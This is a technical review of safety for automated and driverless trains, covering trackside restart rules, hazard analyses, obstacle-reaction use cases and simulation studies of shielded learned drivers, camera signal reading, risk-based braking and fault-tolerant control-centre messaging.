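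EU-Rail's chapters on track occupancy and movement permissions set no equivalent rule for their data, but trains still hold the authorities they received before the restart. With Germany's 40 s radio timer, a train at 40 m/s could run for almost 3 km before it stops, if its authority reaches that far. Detectors would show where the train is but not how far it is allowed to go, so a trackside that had lost its permissions could give the same track to another train. It would need either to preserve the permissions or to grant no new ones until it has accounted for every old authority.

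The trackside must also store active stop orders. A train that has received one keeps it in its own memory and stays where it is. But if the trackside crashes before the order arrives, it will resend the order only if it has a stored copy. It must also record why it stopped each train, or it could revoke an order while the danger remains.

People may have to supply some of the information after a restart. EU-Rail expects that signallers will sometimes need to overwrite an occupancy, for example when a sensor fails, but has not decided how they will do it. A mistake in overwriting could make ETPS treat occupied track as clear.

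### The sequence as a set of states

One state diagram can combine these rules. A train is *running* under normal limits, *restricted* to a lower speed or shorter authority, or *tripping* with its emergency brake on. After a trip it is *held*. Once released, it is *ready* but still has no authority. It is *unlocated* if the trackside has no current record of it.

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
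| Running | Restricted | The on-board unit accepts a lower speed or a nearer end of authority |
| Restricted | Running | The train leaves the restricted area, or the trackside lifts the limit and sends any extension needed |
| Running or restricted | Tripping | An unconditional stop order arrives, or the train passes the end of its authority |
| Tripping | Held | The train stands still, and someone or something acknowledges the trip |
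| Held | Ready | The signaller permits movement, the trackside revokes the stop order, and a restriction covers any danger that may remain |
| Ready | Running or restricted | ETPS grants a new permission, and the train receives the authority |
| Any | Unlocated | The connection stays lost for the set time, or the trackside restarts without a current record |
| Unlocated | Held | The train reconnects, and a stop order was active |
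| Unlocated | Ready | The train reconnects with an accepted position, and no stop order was active |

Two of the conditions go further than the published rules. One is that a restriction must cover any remaining danger before a held train becomes ready. Without this condition, the planner could request track with a rock on it.

The other is the return from unlocated to held. According to the handbook, a train also leaves Trip or Post Trip mode when someone switches off its ETCS unit. It then comes back through start of mission, a different procedure from the release after a trip. If switching off also erased the stop order from the train's memory, the trackside would have the only copy. ETPS already stores the identity of a disconnected train with the unresolved object, so it could store the order there too.

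### A danger that persists and a sensor that flickers

Suppose the rock at km 11.5 is still on the rails, but the signaller thinks it has gone and releases the train. If the track closure depends on a rockfall detector, ETPS refuses the permission and the train stays in the ready state. If the warning came by phone and no detector covers the place, the signaller can delete the closure by mistake, and every check then passes. A driver running on sight might still stop in time, but a driverless train might do so only if it could detect the rock itself.

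A sensor reading that flickers between safe and unsafe can let a train run into danger even when every transition meets its condition. The workshop page lists strong winds among the dangers that could trigger an automatic emergency stop. A train might be standing 1,200 m from an exposed bridge while the wind hovers around the limit and the reading changes every minute. When the reading turns safe, ETPS deletes the closure and the train sets off at 0.5 m/s². The reading turns unsafe again after 60 s, when the train has covered 900 m and is travelling at 30 m/s. With a 3 s delay and the emergency brake from the earlier examples, the train needs 465 m to stop but has only 300 m, so it reaches the bridge at about 20 m/s (72 km/h).

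A waiting period would prevent this. The train would not have moved if the reading had to stay safe for ten minutes before ETPS deleted the closure. The railway could also set the wind speed for reopening the bridge well below the one for closing it, and require a person to release the train after a second stop. EU-Rail's draft allows a sensor state as a condition for deletion, but sets no minimum time that the state must last.

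### Automatic release and release by a person

Automatic release suits dangers whose end a sensor can detect. For example, a wind sensor that has read low for long enough shows that the wind has dropped. But an avalanche detector that reacts to moving snow stops signalling once the snow stops, even if the snow is lying on the track. Someone then has to inspect the track, or the railway needs another sensor that shows whether the rails are clear.

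Leaving every release to a person causes delay. If a signaller has tripped ten trains and needs four minutes to release each one, the last train waits 40 minutes. Passengers may be stuck in a tunnel, and some may try to walk out along the track, which creates a danger for the trains that have already restarted.

A person's decision makes the release safer only if it is based on better information than the computer has, such as a report from staff at the site or a camera image. A signaller who releases a train because the screen shows no fault is only repeating the computer's check. EU-Rail suggests having a second person validate complex restrictions when staff prepare them. The same could be done when staff lift them, but a second person looking at the same screen would add little.

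A train can sometimes move to a better place before anyone has confirmed that the danger is over. Suppose a 200 m train is standing in a tunnel with its front 600 m from the exit, and the reported danger is 2 km beyond the exit. An authority of 800 m would bring the whole train into the open and still leave 1,800 m between it and the danger. With the train's speed limited to 10 m/s, the move would take less than two minutes. ETPS could grant this authority because it doesn't depend on fixed blocks. This is an option only if the report gives a reliable location. If the danger might be inside the tunnel, the signaller has to choose between leaving the passengers there and moving the train over track that nobody has checked.

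## What hazard analyses and railway professionals say

Engineers try to find dilemmas like the one in the tunnel before any train runs. In a hazard analysis, they list everything a system does, ask how each function could fail, judge how bad the result could be, and set a requirement to match. For *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Europe's Rail, 2025), specialists from suppliers and national railways did this for the on-board driving equipment of GoA3 and GoA4 trains. The analysis includes trackside equipment as one of the things that can catch an on-board mistake.

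### One function, from failure to requirement

One of the functions is "regulate traction and braking effort", which turns a planned speed into commands to the motors and brakes. For each output, the analysts considered what happens if it is missing, early, late, wrong, or sent when it shouldn't be. They traced the effects of each failure from the function to the module around it, and then to the train and the railway. If the commanded power is too high, for example, the train may go too fast, pull too hard on its couplings, or move while passengers are boarding.

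The initial target for how often a failure may happen depends on its severity. A failure that could directly kill many people may happen at most 10⁻⁹ times an hour, and one that could kill someone in a very small group at most 10⁻⁷ times an hour. The analysts then looked for existing protection. They needed nothing new for overspeed, because the ETCS specifications fully control that hazard as long as the data entered are correct. They found no existing system similar enough to copy requirements from, since metros run in such different conditions.

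For most hazards, the analysts had to estimate the risk, taking into account barriers that work independently of ATO. Several such barriers keep a train still at a platform: one circuit cuts traction while any door is open, the brake control applies a holding brake at standstill, and ETCS brakes the train if it rolls away.

Excessive pulling force was harder to guard against. The designers said that ATP can cut traction and that ATO can account for a freight train's cargo. The safety team asked which system would detect the excessive force and tell ATP to cut traction. They also pointed out that giving ATO cargo information offers no protection when ATO itself has failed. The proposed barrier, a separate monitor in the train's control system, doesn't exist yet.

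The function's final limit was 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, which is SIL 2. The design assumes "Basic Integrity", the level below SIL 1, which allows 10⁻⁵ or more. In a fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 6,000 hours a year, the SIL 2 limit allows about one such failure every 20 months, while a rate of 10⁻⁵ allows 60 a year. Most of these failures wouldn't cause an accident, but the safety team could not conclude that Basic Integrity was enough.

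Raising the level isn't simple either, because the driving module has to stay compatible with GoA2 trains. Europe's Rail suggests documenting barriers the analysts missed, adding new ones, or having a more dependable on-board module supervise the dangerous outputs. The last option uses the same doer-and-checker pattern inside the train.

A function's safety target depends on how much danger remains after other protections have acted, so a function that sounds critical can have an easy target. Among the other functions, working out the maximum authorised speed carries no safety requirement, because ETCS enforces the limit anyway. Starting the door-opening sequence has a target of 10⁻⁹.

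A traction failure can also be dangerous during a fire, because a burning train may need to keep running until it reaches a safe place, and braking can't make up for lost traction. The safety team asked whether this should make the driving module safety-relevant, but left the question open. They raised a similar problem with the passenger alarm. Under today's rule, the train brakes if the driver doesn't acknowledge the alarm within 10 s. On a driverless train, the alarm might go to a control centre instead, and a lost connection could then stop the train in a tunnel.

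An earlier project had already raised some of these concerns when it identified hazards in the driving module, but its safety experts did little more than give the designers a list. Several gaps remained in the next version of the specification.

### Orders that are unsafe although nothing has broken

Analysing functions one at a time works well for equipment failures, but it can miss an accident in which every component works and someone gives the wrong order for the situation. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) focuses on the orders instead. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives, identify when each order would be unsafe, and look for why a person or system would give it.

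*Towards applying STPA to autonomous railway systems* (Tonk, Boussif and El-Koursi, 2025) includes a diagram of how European GoA2 trains are controlled. Planners send timetables to an operations manager, who works for the infrastructure manager, and to a supervisor at the train company. Traffic management and automatic route setting command the interlocking. ATO and the driver both control the train, within the limits ETCS sets.

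Tonk and colleagues ended their analysis there, before examining any orders. As an illustration, the next table applies the method's four questions to the orders "slow down" and "stop". It uses the earlier train at 40 m/s, which needs 1,120 m to slow to 20 m/s on the service brake and 787 m to stop on the emergency brake.

| When is the order unsafe? | "Slow down" | "Stop" |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The train passes a work site at full speed | The train runs onto points that have lost their position |
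| It comes when it shouldn't | The train crawls past a fire beside the track | The train stops in a smoke-filled tunnel |
| It comes at the wrong time | The train is 1,000 m from the restriction and still too fast when it gets there | The train is 750 m from the hazard and can't stop short |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The front of the train speeds up while the rear is still on damaged track | The order ends with a rock still on the rails, or lasts until passengers climb out |

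The questions overlap with the failure modes in the Europe's Rail analysis, so both methods would find many of the same hazards. STPA adds most in its last step, the search for reasons. For example, when a signaller releases a train while a rock is still on the rails, more reliable axle counters wouldn't help, because the signaller lacks feedback about the rock.

The diagram also shows a role of the driver that a driverless railway has to replace. The driver receives instructions from both the infrastructure manager and the train company, and can notice when they conflict. With nobody in the cab, the two organisations could each wait for the other to deal with a stopped train. Tonk and colleagues plan to extend the structure to GoA3 and GoA4, which should make such gaps easier to find.

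### A reaction for each kind of detection

A driverless train also needs instructions for responding to what a driver would have seen. In Europe's Rail's *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (2023), operators and suppliers condensed 59 situations into 21 detailed use cases, many of which include a sequence of steps from detection to restart.

| Detection | Reaction | Before normal running resumes |
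|---|---|---|
| Trackside sensors find people on the line | Stop traffic, cut the power, lower speeds or run on sight | Someone checks by camera or on site that the people have gone |
| The train finds animals or objects on its track | Emergency brake if they are too close, otherwise slow down and perhaps scare them off | The train's sensors report the track free |
| The train feels an unusual impact | Stop and stay put | A supervisor checks the video and sends someone if in doubt |
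| The train can't make out its own track ahead | Slow down to suit the distance it can make out, or stop | Recognition returns, or the trackside arranges another way to continue, such as a remote driver |
| A sensor or person reports a fire beside the line | Pass at a safe speed or stop before it | The incident manager reports that the fire is out |
| The train finds a flood it can't cross | Stop before it, or if that fails, try to reverse out, cross slowly or stay put, in that order | The control centres issue a new plan |

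In the chain for people on the line, the choice among four reactions depends on "the immediate danger", but there is no rule for judging that danger. The release rules also differ, since a visual check is required for people on the track, while the train's own sensors are enough for animals. Relying on the sensors is quicker, but it is risky if a cow is still nearby, hidden behind a bush.

The train's response depends on whether it recognises a person, an animal or an object. For a person, it must always try to stop. For an animal, it sounds the horn first, and its next step depends on the animal's size. Size is a poor guide to the danger an object poses, since a small piece of stone or metal can derail a train. If the predicted damage is minor, an optional rule lets the train continue below 50 km/h until it has passed the point of collision.

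The software could classify a crouching person as an object, and the optional rule might then let the train carry on. Europe's Rail suggests reacting cautiously to anything above a certain size, however the software classifies it. This makes safety less dependent on the classifier but causes more unnecessary stops. However, the working definition of an obstacle is about 50 cm by 50 cm as seen from the train, and a person lying between the rails may be lower than that.

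If the train can identify only the next 300 m of its own track, it must keep to about 17 m/s (62 km/h) to stop within that distance, assuming the same service brake and 3 s delay as before. Picking out the wrong track at a set of points is worse, because the train may ignore a real obstacle and brake for one on the neighbouring line. Europe's Rail had yet to set a safety integrity level (SIL) for track identification.

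The fire chain has both a maximum and a minimum speed. Trains must pass slowly to protect firefighters beside the track, but the heat makes it dangerous to linger. If no speed satisfies both limits, operations staff close the line. If a train already has a movement authority and would stop beside the fire, a person decides whether it should run through. If it has to stop there, the track behind it must stay reserved so that it can reverse. The trackside system normally releases the track behind a train as it moves on, so it would need an exception for this case.

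### When the trackside proposes the movement

In these chains, the trackside equipment mostly reacts to what a person or device has found. Europe's Rail's *Autonomous Route Setting (AnRS) conceptual studies* (2025) describes trackside equipment that also proposes movements. Small computers near points and passing loops would receive each train's position, speed and direction, decide which train goes first, and request the route from the interlocking, which would still check the request.

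To show the need for this, the study team searched 3,614 European accident and incident records from 2002 to 2023. They found 80 directly connected to operating an interlocking and narrowed these to ten collisions and five near misses, three of which they describe in detail.

In Sweden in 2008, a dispatcher began a shift with a display that did not show the trains' actual positions. Traffic was heavy, and the telephone support failed. When the driver of a passenger train reported a red signal, the display showed an empty line, but the signal would not clear. The dispatcher gave spoken permission to pass it. The driver then saw that the points were set towards a siding and stopped on them. A shunting movement coming the other way also stopped in time. The study team blame out-of-date information and the lack of a separate check.

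At Rybnik Towarowy in Poland in 2019, a signaller sent a helper locomotive to track 309 instead of 308. Its driver coupled it to a row of empty wagons, believing they were the train that needed help. A brake test between the two locomotives failed, but the drivers went ahead. The helper pushed the empty wagons into the side of the departing train, derailing three of them. The study team think a system supervising the routes could have warned the signaller.

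At Bolna in Norway in 2022, a dispatcher reset the points while the last wagon of a freight train was still within them. An approaching passenger train had to use its emergency brake to avoid a collision. In this case, the team recommend assistance with setting the points.

All three cases support a stronger checker more than a computer that chooses routes. In Sweden the signal stayed red, but the dispatcher's spoken permission bypassed it. A rule that no train moves without a checked authority might have prevented that, whereas a better route planner wouldn't have. In Norway, it would have been enough to check that the points were clear of vehicles before moving them. In Poland, a person or system needed to compare the locomotive's actual track with the planned one.

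The near misses also show how much railways still rely on drivers to spot danger. In both, someone in a cab saw it and braked. A driverless train would have needed its own way to detect wrongly set points or a wagon in the way, or a trackside system that kept it from reaching them.

Europe's Rail suggests that after a communication failure, a local computer might reroute trains by coordinating with its neighbours, but that coordination also requires communication. Holding the trains at the end of their existing authorities would be safer. When the study came out, the team had planned a laboratory test but had no results.

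### Where machine learning meets the standards

The route-setting concept includes "trained logic" for junctions, and software that recognises obstacles usually learns from examples too. Railway software standards suit programs for which engineers write down the requirements, trace each one to the code, and test it. Nobody writes the rule that a learned classifier uses to tell a crouching person from a bag, so engineers have no written rule to review. Testing the classifier on a million images shows how it handled those images, but conditions on the railway, such as fog, may differ from those in the test.

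Haxthausen and colleagues reported in 2022 that AI-based software was limited to SIL 1. Under the Europe's Rail targets, that ceiling would rule out learned software for at least two functions. The on-board function that chooses a reaction to an incident has a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, or SIL 2, which is one level above the ceiling. The function that imitates a driver's actions has a limit of 10⁻⁹, or SIL 4. The safety analysis leaves perception, where learned software is most likely to be used, to another team.

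In its December 2025 revision, Europe's Rail still could not identify a code of practice for GoA3 and GoA4 in complex railway environments. Existing codes usually assume that a driver is in charge. A supplier therefore has to argue each case from its risks instead of simply showing compliance with an accepted rule.

The doer-and-checker pattern can avoid the problem in junction logic, because a conventional interlocking can check every route the machine-learned component proposes. Obstacle detection on an open line has no such check unless the railway installs separate sensors.

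### Why experts can't supply the failure rate

A target of 10⁻⁷ failures an hour is a limit that a product must meet, not a measurement of how often it fails. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below that limit would take about 30 million hours of operation without such a failure. The 1,000 trains in the earlier example would need five years to accumulate those hours. They would need 500 years for a limit of 10⁻⁹, so the strictest claims are based on design and proof.

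The estimates behind the targets also involve judgement. Analysts decide how much credit to give a human barrier based on the task, the working conditions and stress. The Swedish dispatcher was new to the shift, busy and without telephone support, so a score suited to an ordinary morning would have been too generous that day.

The analysts also assume that the barriers are fully independent of ATO. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 demands and are independent, both fail once in 10,000. But if one in ten failures of the first has a cause that also disables the second, such as a fault in a shared speed sensor, both fail about once in 900. The experts can find the shared sensor by studying the design, but they need data to know how often it fails.

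Accident records don't fill the gap. The study's table lists 512 entries for the Czech Republic and seven for Switzerland, a difference that probably reflects reporting habits more than safety. The study also gives two figures for Germany, 231 in the table and 522 in the text. Even perfect records would cover only the occasions when something went wrong. To estimate the risk of spoken permissions to pass a red signal, researchers would also have to count the permissions that dispatchers gave without incident.

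## Simulations of learned drivers, safety checks and communication faults

Accident records that predate a driving system can't show how it behaves in danger, so researchers use simulations, in which a train can pass a red signal hundreds of times without hurting anyone. Five studies published between 2023 and 2026 cover a learned metro driver, a camera that reads signals, a rule for choosing the brake, a driverless trip from depot to station, and faults in a control centre. As with the proved controllers, their safety results mean little without a measure of how far the train travelled.

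### Replacing an action and stopping the train

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, states that this method does not guarantee safety during learning or afterwards. A shield is a safety check between the program and the controls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the shield masks, rejects or changes an unsafe action before it takes effect.

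Some shields act before the program chooses an action. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield calculates the risk of every action in every state of a small simulated world. It then hides the actions above a set risk, such as 1% or 0.1%, and the program chooses from the rest. Other shields let the program choose first and replace any unsafe choice.

*How to ensure a safe control strategy?* (Zhao, 2023) gives a simple railway example. A train has a limit of 120 km/h, and the shield must keep it between 1 and 119 km/h. The program can accelerate, coast or brake, but must coast between accelerating and braking. If the train is travelling at 118.9 km/h and the program commands further acceleration, the shield makes it coast instead, so the train loses almost no time and the passengers notice nothing.

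Replacing an action takes more knowledge than stopping the train, because the shield needs an alternative that is safe now and leaves another safe action for the next step. On a 1% downhill slope, a coasting train gains up to 0.36 km/h every second. A train coasting at 118.9 km/h would pass 119 km/h in about 0.3 s, so the shield has to cut the power earlier. Stopping requires less prediction, since the brake is nearly always available and a stationary train is usually safe. But a stop causes delay, may need a release procedure, and can leave passengers in a tunnel.

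The trackside system ETPS does neither: it refuses an unsafe request, and the train keeps the authority it already has.

### A metro driver trained behind a shield

Zhao simulated a learned driver on eight stretches of Line 17 of the Chengdu metro, in both directions. The driver chose how much power or braking to apply, and its reward depended on energy use, punctuality and comfort. When a command was unsafe, a search program simulated each safe alternative a few steps ahead, dropped the branches that led to an unsafe state, and picked the alternative with the highest expected reward. A second neural network learned from the best past runs, so that the driver would need fewer corrections.

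The train never exceeded the speed limit in the results for these 16 journeys. With one of the two learning algorithms tested, an ordinary shield made an average of 18 to 104 corrections per run, depending on the journey, while Zhao's full system made fewer than one. With the other algorithm, the ordinary shield averaged 19 to 136 corrections and the full system 0.2 to 27. Most decisions took less than 0.02 s, well within the usual 0.2 s control cycle.

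The learned driver was less good at keeping time. With either algorithm, its average time was longer than the timetabled time on 15 of the 16 journeys. The average delay exceeded Zhao's 30 s margin on two journeys with one algorithm and three with the other. When Zhao used a network trained on one stretch of track to drive on another, a journey timetabled at 276 s took 1,147 s.

A program that demands full power at every step may still complete its journey, because the shield slows the train each time it gets too fast. In one of Zhao's tests, the shield corrected such a program 102 times on one stretch. A clean speed record is therefore no evidence that the program has learned to drive, and the number of corrections is a better measure. The shield covered only speed and the order of commands, so the result does not extend to signals, obstacles or other trains.

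### False stop signals in a shunting yard

Zhao's shield always had the correct speed and limit, but a train that reads lineside signals with a camera may have the wrong limit. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, simulated such a train in a small shunting yard. They fed images from videos of the real track to a neural network, which had to find the signals and tell "stop" from "proceed".

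One of the two safeguards tried, the shield, was a formal model of the train's control logic with a map of the signals. It ignored any signal the network reported that wasn't on the map, and stopped the train if the network found no signal where the map showed one. The other, certified control, required the network to output a cut-out of the image around the signal as evidence. A small conventional program, which is easier to verify than the network, then checked the cut-out for expected features, such as the right contours, and rejected the detection if it didn't find them.

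Gruteser and colleagues ran six combinations 500 times each. A run ended when a dangerous situation arose or the train could go no further. In one variant, the checker did not check stop signals, so that it could never wrongly reject one.

| Shield with map | Certificate checker | Distance (model units) | Runs without danger | False detections | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 6.4 | 100% | 500 | None listed |
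| No | All except stop signals | 6.1 | 100% | 500 | None listed |
| No | All signals | 221.2 | 63.2% | 0 | 2,335 |
| Yes | None | 247.8 | 82.8% | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Yes | All except stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% | 20,993 | 8,929 |
| Yes | All signals | 216.8 | 63.0% | 0 | 2,094 |

The two controllers with perfect safety were useless because, in every run, the network detected a stop signal that didn't exist and the train halted before it came near a real one. The shield solved this problem by ignoring signals detected in the wrong places, although the network still produced thousands of false detections.

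Adding the full checker to the shield removed all the false detections but cut the share of safe runs from 82.8% to 63.0%. Gruteser and colleagues examined the runs and traced the drop to signals that changed after the train had read them. If the network correctly reads a signal as "proceed", the shield lets the train continue because it has found a signal where the map shows one. If the signal then changes back to "stop" and the checker wrongly rejects the new reading, the train runs past the signal. The shield doesn't intervene because it checks only that the train has found the signal, not that the reading is still current.

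With 500 runs per controller, a drop of 20 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 82.8% and 80.4% could easily be. Leaving stop signals unchecked therefore did no clear harm, but it brought no benefit.

These percentages are not accident rates for a real yard, because the simulation had a 25% chance at each step of changing something around the train, such as a signal, and the network was a custom model that its developers knew to be imperfect. The more useful finding is that a checker limited to rejecting detections makes the train safer when it rejects a false "proceed" and less safe when it rejects a true "stop". A trackside system that sends the limit by radio avoids this problem because the train doesn't have to detect the signal change, but it depends on the message getting through.

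Lecomte (2025), in *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs*, applies a similar idea to finding the track. A neural network proposes the path of the rails ahead, and a formally developed controller tests whether that path fits physical and geometric constraints. Lecomte presents it as a proof of concept that needs more work before industrial use. Such a test can reject a path with an impossible bend, but at a set of points both branches are possible, so geometry alone can't show that the network has picked the wrong one.

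### Choosing the brake from an estimated risk

*A POMDP-based approach for obstacle avoidance in autonomous trains* (Chelouati, Boussif and colleagues, 2025) uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical way to choose actions when sensors give only an uncertain picture of the true situation. The model retains how sure the system is about a signal or obstacle, information that a yes-or-no reading discards.

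The model describes the situation by five properties. Each value carries points, which add up to a risk score.

| Property | Values and points |
|---|---|
| Distance to the obstacle | Far 0, medium 3, close 6, critical 9 |
| Relative speed | Moving away 0, stable or approaching slowly 2, approaching quickly 4 |
| Type of obstacle | Static object 0, moving object 2, another train 4 |
| Track | Normal 0, slippery 1 |
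| Brakes | Normal 0, degraded 2 |

The values combine into 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 possible states. A score up to 7 means low risk, 8 to 11 moderate, 12 to 15 high, and 16 or more critical. The train can either keep its speed, apply the service brake, or apply the emergency brake.

Because the sensors can be wrong, the model gives each state a probability and updates it with every reading. Suppose the initial probability that the rails are slippery is 10%, and the sensor is wrong one time in ten. One "slippery" reading raises the probability to 50%, and a second raises it to 90% if the sensor's errors are independent. The model then picks the action with the highest expected reward over time. The reward is negative when the action doesn't suit the risk. At critical risk, any action other than the emergency brake carries a penalty of 100.

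In the two middle categories, the published formula penalises every action except the emergency brake at moderate risk, and every action except the service brake at high risk. These are probably swapped, since the text describes the service brake as a response to emerging risks. As printed, the formula favours the gentler service brake even when a person is walking on the track at critical distance and the train is approaching quickly on dry rails with good brakes. That situation scores 9 + 4 + 2 = 15, which counts only as high risk.

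A deeper weakness of the scoring is that low scores elsewhere can offset a critical distance. Only 13 of the 36 states with an obstacle at critical distance count as critical risk. Yet if an obstacle is closer than the service-brake stopping distance, the service brake won't stop the train in time, whatever the obstacle is. Slippery rails add only one point, although in the earlier braking example they lengthened the emergency stop from 787 m to 1,009 m. Chelouati and colleagues chose the weights by their own judgement and say that historical data could replace it. A safer design would use the score only to choose between actions that a braking calculation has already allowed.

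In simulation, the estimated risk category matched the true one in 96.3% of steps. Chelouati and colleagues don't say how many of the other 3.7% were underestimates, the dangerous kind of error. The average reward was −3.19 per step, which could come from a penalty of 5 in 64% of steps or, far worse, a penalty of 100 in about 3% of steps. In two plotted encounters, the train brakes as the risk rises and holds its speed when the risk is low. The paper doesn't report the number of collisions or compare the model with a simpler rule, so it shows that the model can track risk but not that it prevents more accidents.

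### A driverless trip from the depot

Jousselin and Bourhis (2026), in *Yard to station automatic movement model report*, combine the camera and the braking calculation in one simulated train. Their work for the French operator SNCF is deliverable D31.5 of a Europe's Rail project. An earlier deliverable, D31.4, set the architecture and the scenarios. The train drives itself at GoA4 from a depot to a station, following only lineside signals.

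A camera reads each signal in a virtual 3D landscape, and software turns the reading into a movement authority. A clear signal lets the train run two blocks ahead, a warning signal one block, and a stop signal none. The driving software uses this authority to calculate a supervised speed envelope, which is the highest speed the train can run at each point without ETCS intervening. The envelope is the lowest of several curves: the speed limit plus a small tolerance, the braking curves for every place where the train must slow or stop, and acceleration curves where the limit rises. The train then runs at the lowest of its safety, timetable and stopping speeds, as in ordinary ATO.

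The braking curves differed from those of ERA's own calculation tool by less than 1%. The complete model also passed its three main scenarios:

- With every signal clear, the train stopped 6 cm from its mark at the station.
- With a stop signal on the way, it waited at the signal, restarted, and again stopped 6 cm from its mark.
- With a 30 km/h limit over a set of points, it kept to the limit and stopped 10 cm from its mark.

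In the run with the stop signal, the train also applied its emergency brakes unnecessarily. After the restart, the next signal was clear, but the camera detected it late. The train's movement authority was about to run out, so it braked for a limit that no longer applied. This error was on the safe side, but on a busy line it could happen at many signals a day.

The restart depended entirely on the camera. The train had to stop 10 m short of the signal, because the light might have been out of view from any closer. When the signal changed from stop to warning, the software extended the train's movement authority by 510 m and the train set off. No one checked the camera's reading, so a false one would have started the train.

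Jousselin and Bourhis estimate an 86% chance of reading a signal correctly from a single real image. The software therefore combines 70 images, about 3 s of video, during which a train at 60 km/h travels 50 m. Their simulation processed only 6.5 images a second. At that rate, processing 70 images would take nearly 11 s, and a real train at the same speed would travel 180 m. They expect a graphics processor to process the images fast enough.

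The camera software alone gave unstable readings in bad weather or darkness, and Jousselin and Bourhis mark that target as failed. The complete train coped with rain, snow, fog, sunset and night, but they tested this only with every signal clear, so the tests don't show whether the train would stop at a red light in fog.

If the camera can't read a signal, the software treats it as the most restrictive plausible one, which is a warning after a clear signal and a stop after a warning. This works as long as a warning comes before every stop. It fails if a signaller puts a signal back to stop in an emergency after the train has passed a clear one. This failure resembles the dangerous case in the shunting yard.

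In this model, the driving software calculates its own envelope. Jousselin and Bourhis did not model ATP, so no independent system checks that envelope. If the camera misreads a stop signal as clear, the software calculates an accurate envelope for the wrong authority, and the train passes the signal without leaving the envelope.

### When a message is missing or false

Radio-based railways rely on communication rather than cameras, so the messages themselves must be checked. *GEOSHIELD* (Cai and Phan, 2025) describes a method for detecting false or missing messages between a control centre and its trains. It assumes "Byzantine" faults, in which a computer may do anything, including sending a false movement authority, delaying messages or working together with other faulty computers. A hacker or some hardware failures could cause such faults.

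GeoShield detects a computer fault and recovers from it before the train can get into danger. This needs only two copies of each task, in a group of at least three computers. If one of the two is faulty, the other detects that their results differ. Outvoting the faulty computer at every step would instead take four copies of each task to tolerate one fault.

Each side also sends regular "heartbeat" messages. After the control centre sends an authority, a later heartbeat must carry proof that enough of the centre's computers endorsed it. If the proof is missing, the train treats the authority as false and asks for a new one. If either a heartbeat or a correct authority fails to arrive within a set time, the system goes into safe mode.

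Cai and Phan prove an upper limit on the time from detecting a fault to starting recovery or entering safe mode everywhere:

D = 2 × (Δ + R + 2L + E + T)

R is the time between heartbeats, T the time allowed for one to arrive, L the longest message delay within a site, E the time to build a heartbeat, and Δ the variation in detection time. In the railway test, R was 1 s and T was 0.2 s, so D is a little over 2.4 s. Local recovery takes more time, and if another fault occurs in the meantime, the delay starts again. A braking calculation has to include all of this time. For a train at 40 m/s, 2.4 s adds 96 m to its stopping distance.

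In one test, a train runs at 90 m/s (324 km/h) towards an obstacle 10 km away, and a compromised computer sends it a false authority to travel 20 km. Without GeoShield, the driver sees the obstacle from 3 km and applies the emergency brake, but the train needs 3,375 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 30 m/s. With GeoShield, the false authority arrives at 35.10 s, the proof has not appeared by 36.00 s, and a corrected authority arrives at 36.08 s. The train travels less than 90 m between the false authority and the corrected one. It uses the emergency brake briefly, then returns to the service brake and stops before the obstacle.

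Cai and Phan also reran a simplified version of the 2011 train collision at Wenzhou in China. Two trains run 10 km apart at 90 m/s. At 10.0 s, lightning cuts off the front train, which brakes to a stop and later moves on at 20 km/h. Without GeoShield, the driver behind gets a warning only at 120 s, too late to avoid a collision. With GeoShield, the control centre doesn't receive the heartbeat due at 10.0 s and enters safe mode at 10.2 s. It then shortens the following train's authority to the front train's last known location, and the trains don't collide.

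Reacting within 0.2 s was much faster than this case required. Even if the front train had stopped instantly, the control centre would have had about 36 s to apply the following train's service brake in time, or 73 s to apply its emergency brake. An automatic reaction after 30 s would also have prevented the collision, so the rerun is stronger evidence for automatic detection than for GeoShield in particular. The rerun also tests only the lost connection, whereas Cai and Phan attribute the real accident partly to a faulty control unit that let the second train proceed.

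GeoShield's clearer advantage is in avoiding needless stops. A compromised computer could keep forcing the railway into safe mode by withholding messages. GeoShield scores each computer on punctuality and takes tasks away from those that score badly. In 10,000 simulations of 30 days each, the chance of avoiding safe mode for the whole month was 99.9% with well-chosen settings and 10.7% without scoring. Removing a computer after a single late message worked badly, because it often removed healthy computers and gave their tasks to the compromised one.

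The copies help only if they fail independently. If every computer runs the same faulty program, they will all approve the same false movement authority.

### Where the checks run and how the results compare

| Study | Location of the check | Collisions or violations | Needless stops or delay | Reaction or recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao | On board | No overspeeds on 16 journeys | Slower than the timetable on 15 of 16 | Most decisions under 0.02 s |
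| Gruteser and colleagues | In the train's control logic, with a map | Danger in 17–37% of runs where the train made progress | False stops in every run with neither the shield nor the full checker | Not measured |
| Chelouati and colleagues | On board | Not reported | No braking at low risk in two plotted encounters | Not reported |
| Jousselin and Bourhis | On board, from lineside signals | None in three scenarios | One emergency braking for a clear signal | Restarts when the camera reads the new signal, no time given |
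| Cai and Phan | Control centre and train | No collision in two railway tests with GeoShield | 99.9% chance of a month without safe mode | A little over 2.4 s, plus local recovery |

Only Cai and Phan put part of the check in trackside equipment, and they check whether a message is genuine and on time. They don't examine how the control centre decides which track is free, or compare a gentle correction with an immediate emergency stop for trains at different distances. Europe's Rail has left the choice between those two responses open.

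Jousselin and Bourhis come closest to testing trackside logic in a separate exercise with two trains, four track sections and three signals. They used a verification program to search for any case in which both trains were in the same section. It found one immediately because nothing prevented the trains from starting in the same section. After they ruled that out, it found no others. The result also assumes that the train in front only moves forward, so it doesn't cover a train that rolls back.

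### What the simulations leave out

Jousselin and Bourhis gave their train its exact position and an exact model of its brakes, which a real train does not have. They also left out obstacles and other dangerous situations, so they did not test how their driverless train reacts in an emergency. Cai and Phan assume that sensors, brakes and network equipment work correctly. They had no railway network to measure, so they tested their assumptions about message delays on servers in American data centres and research facilities.

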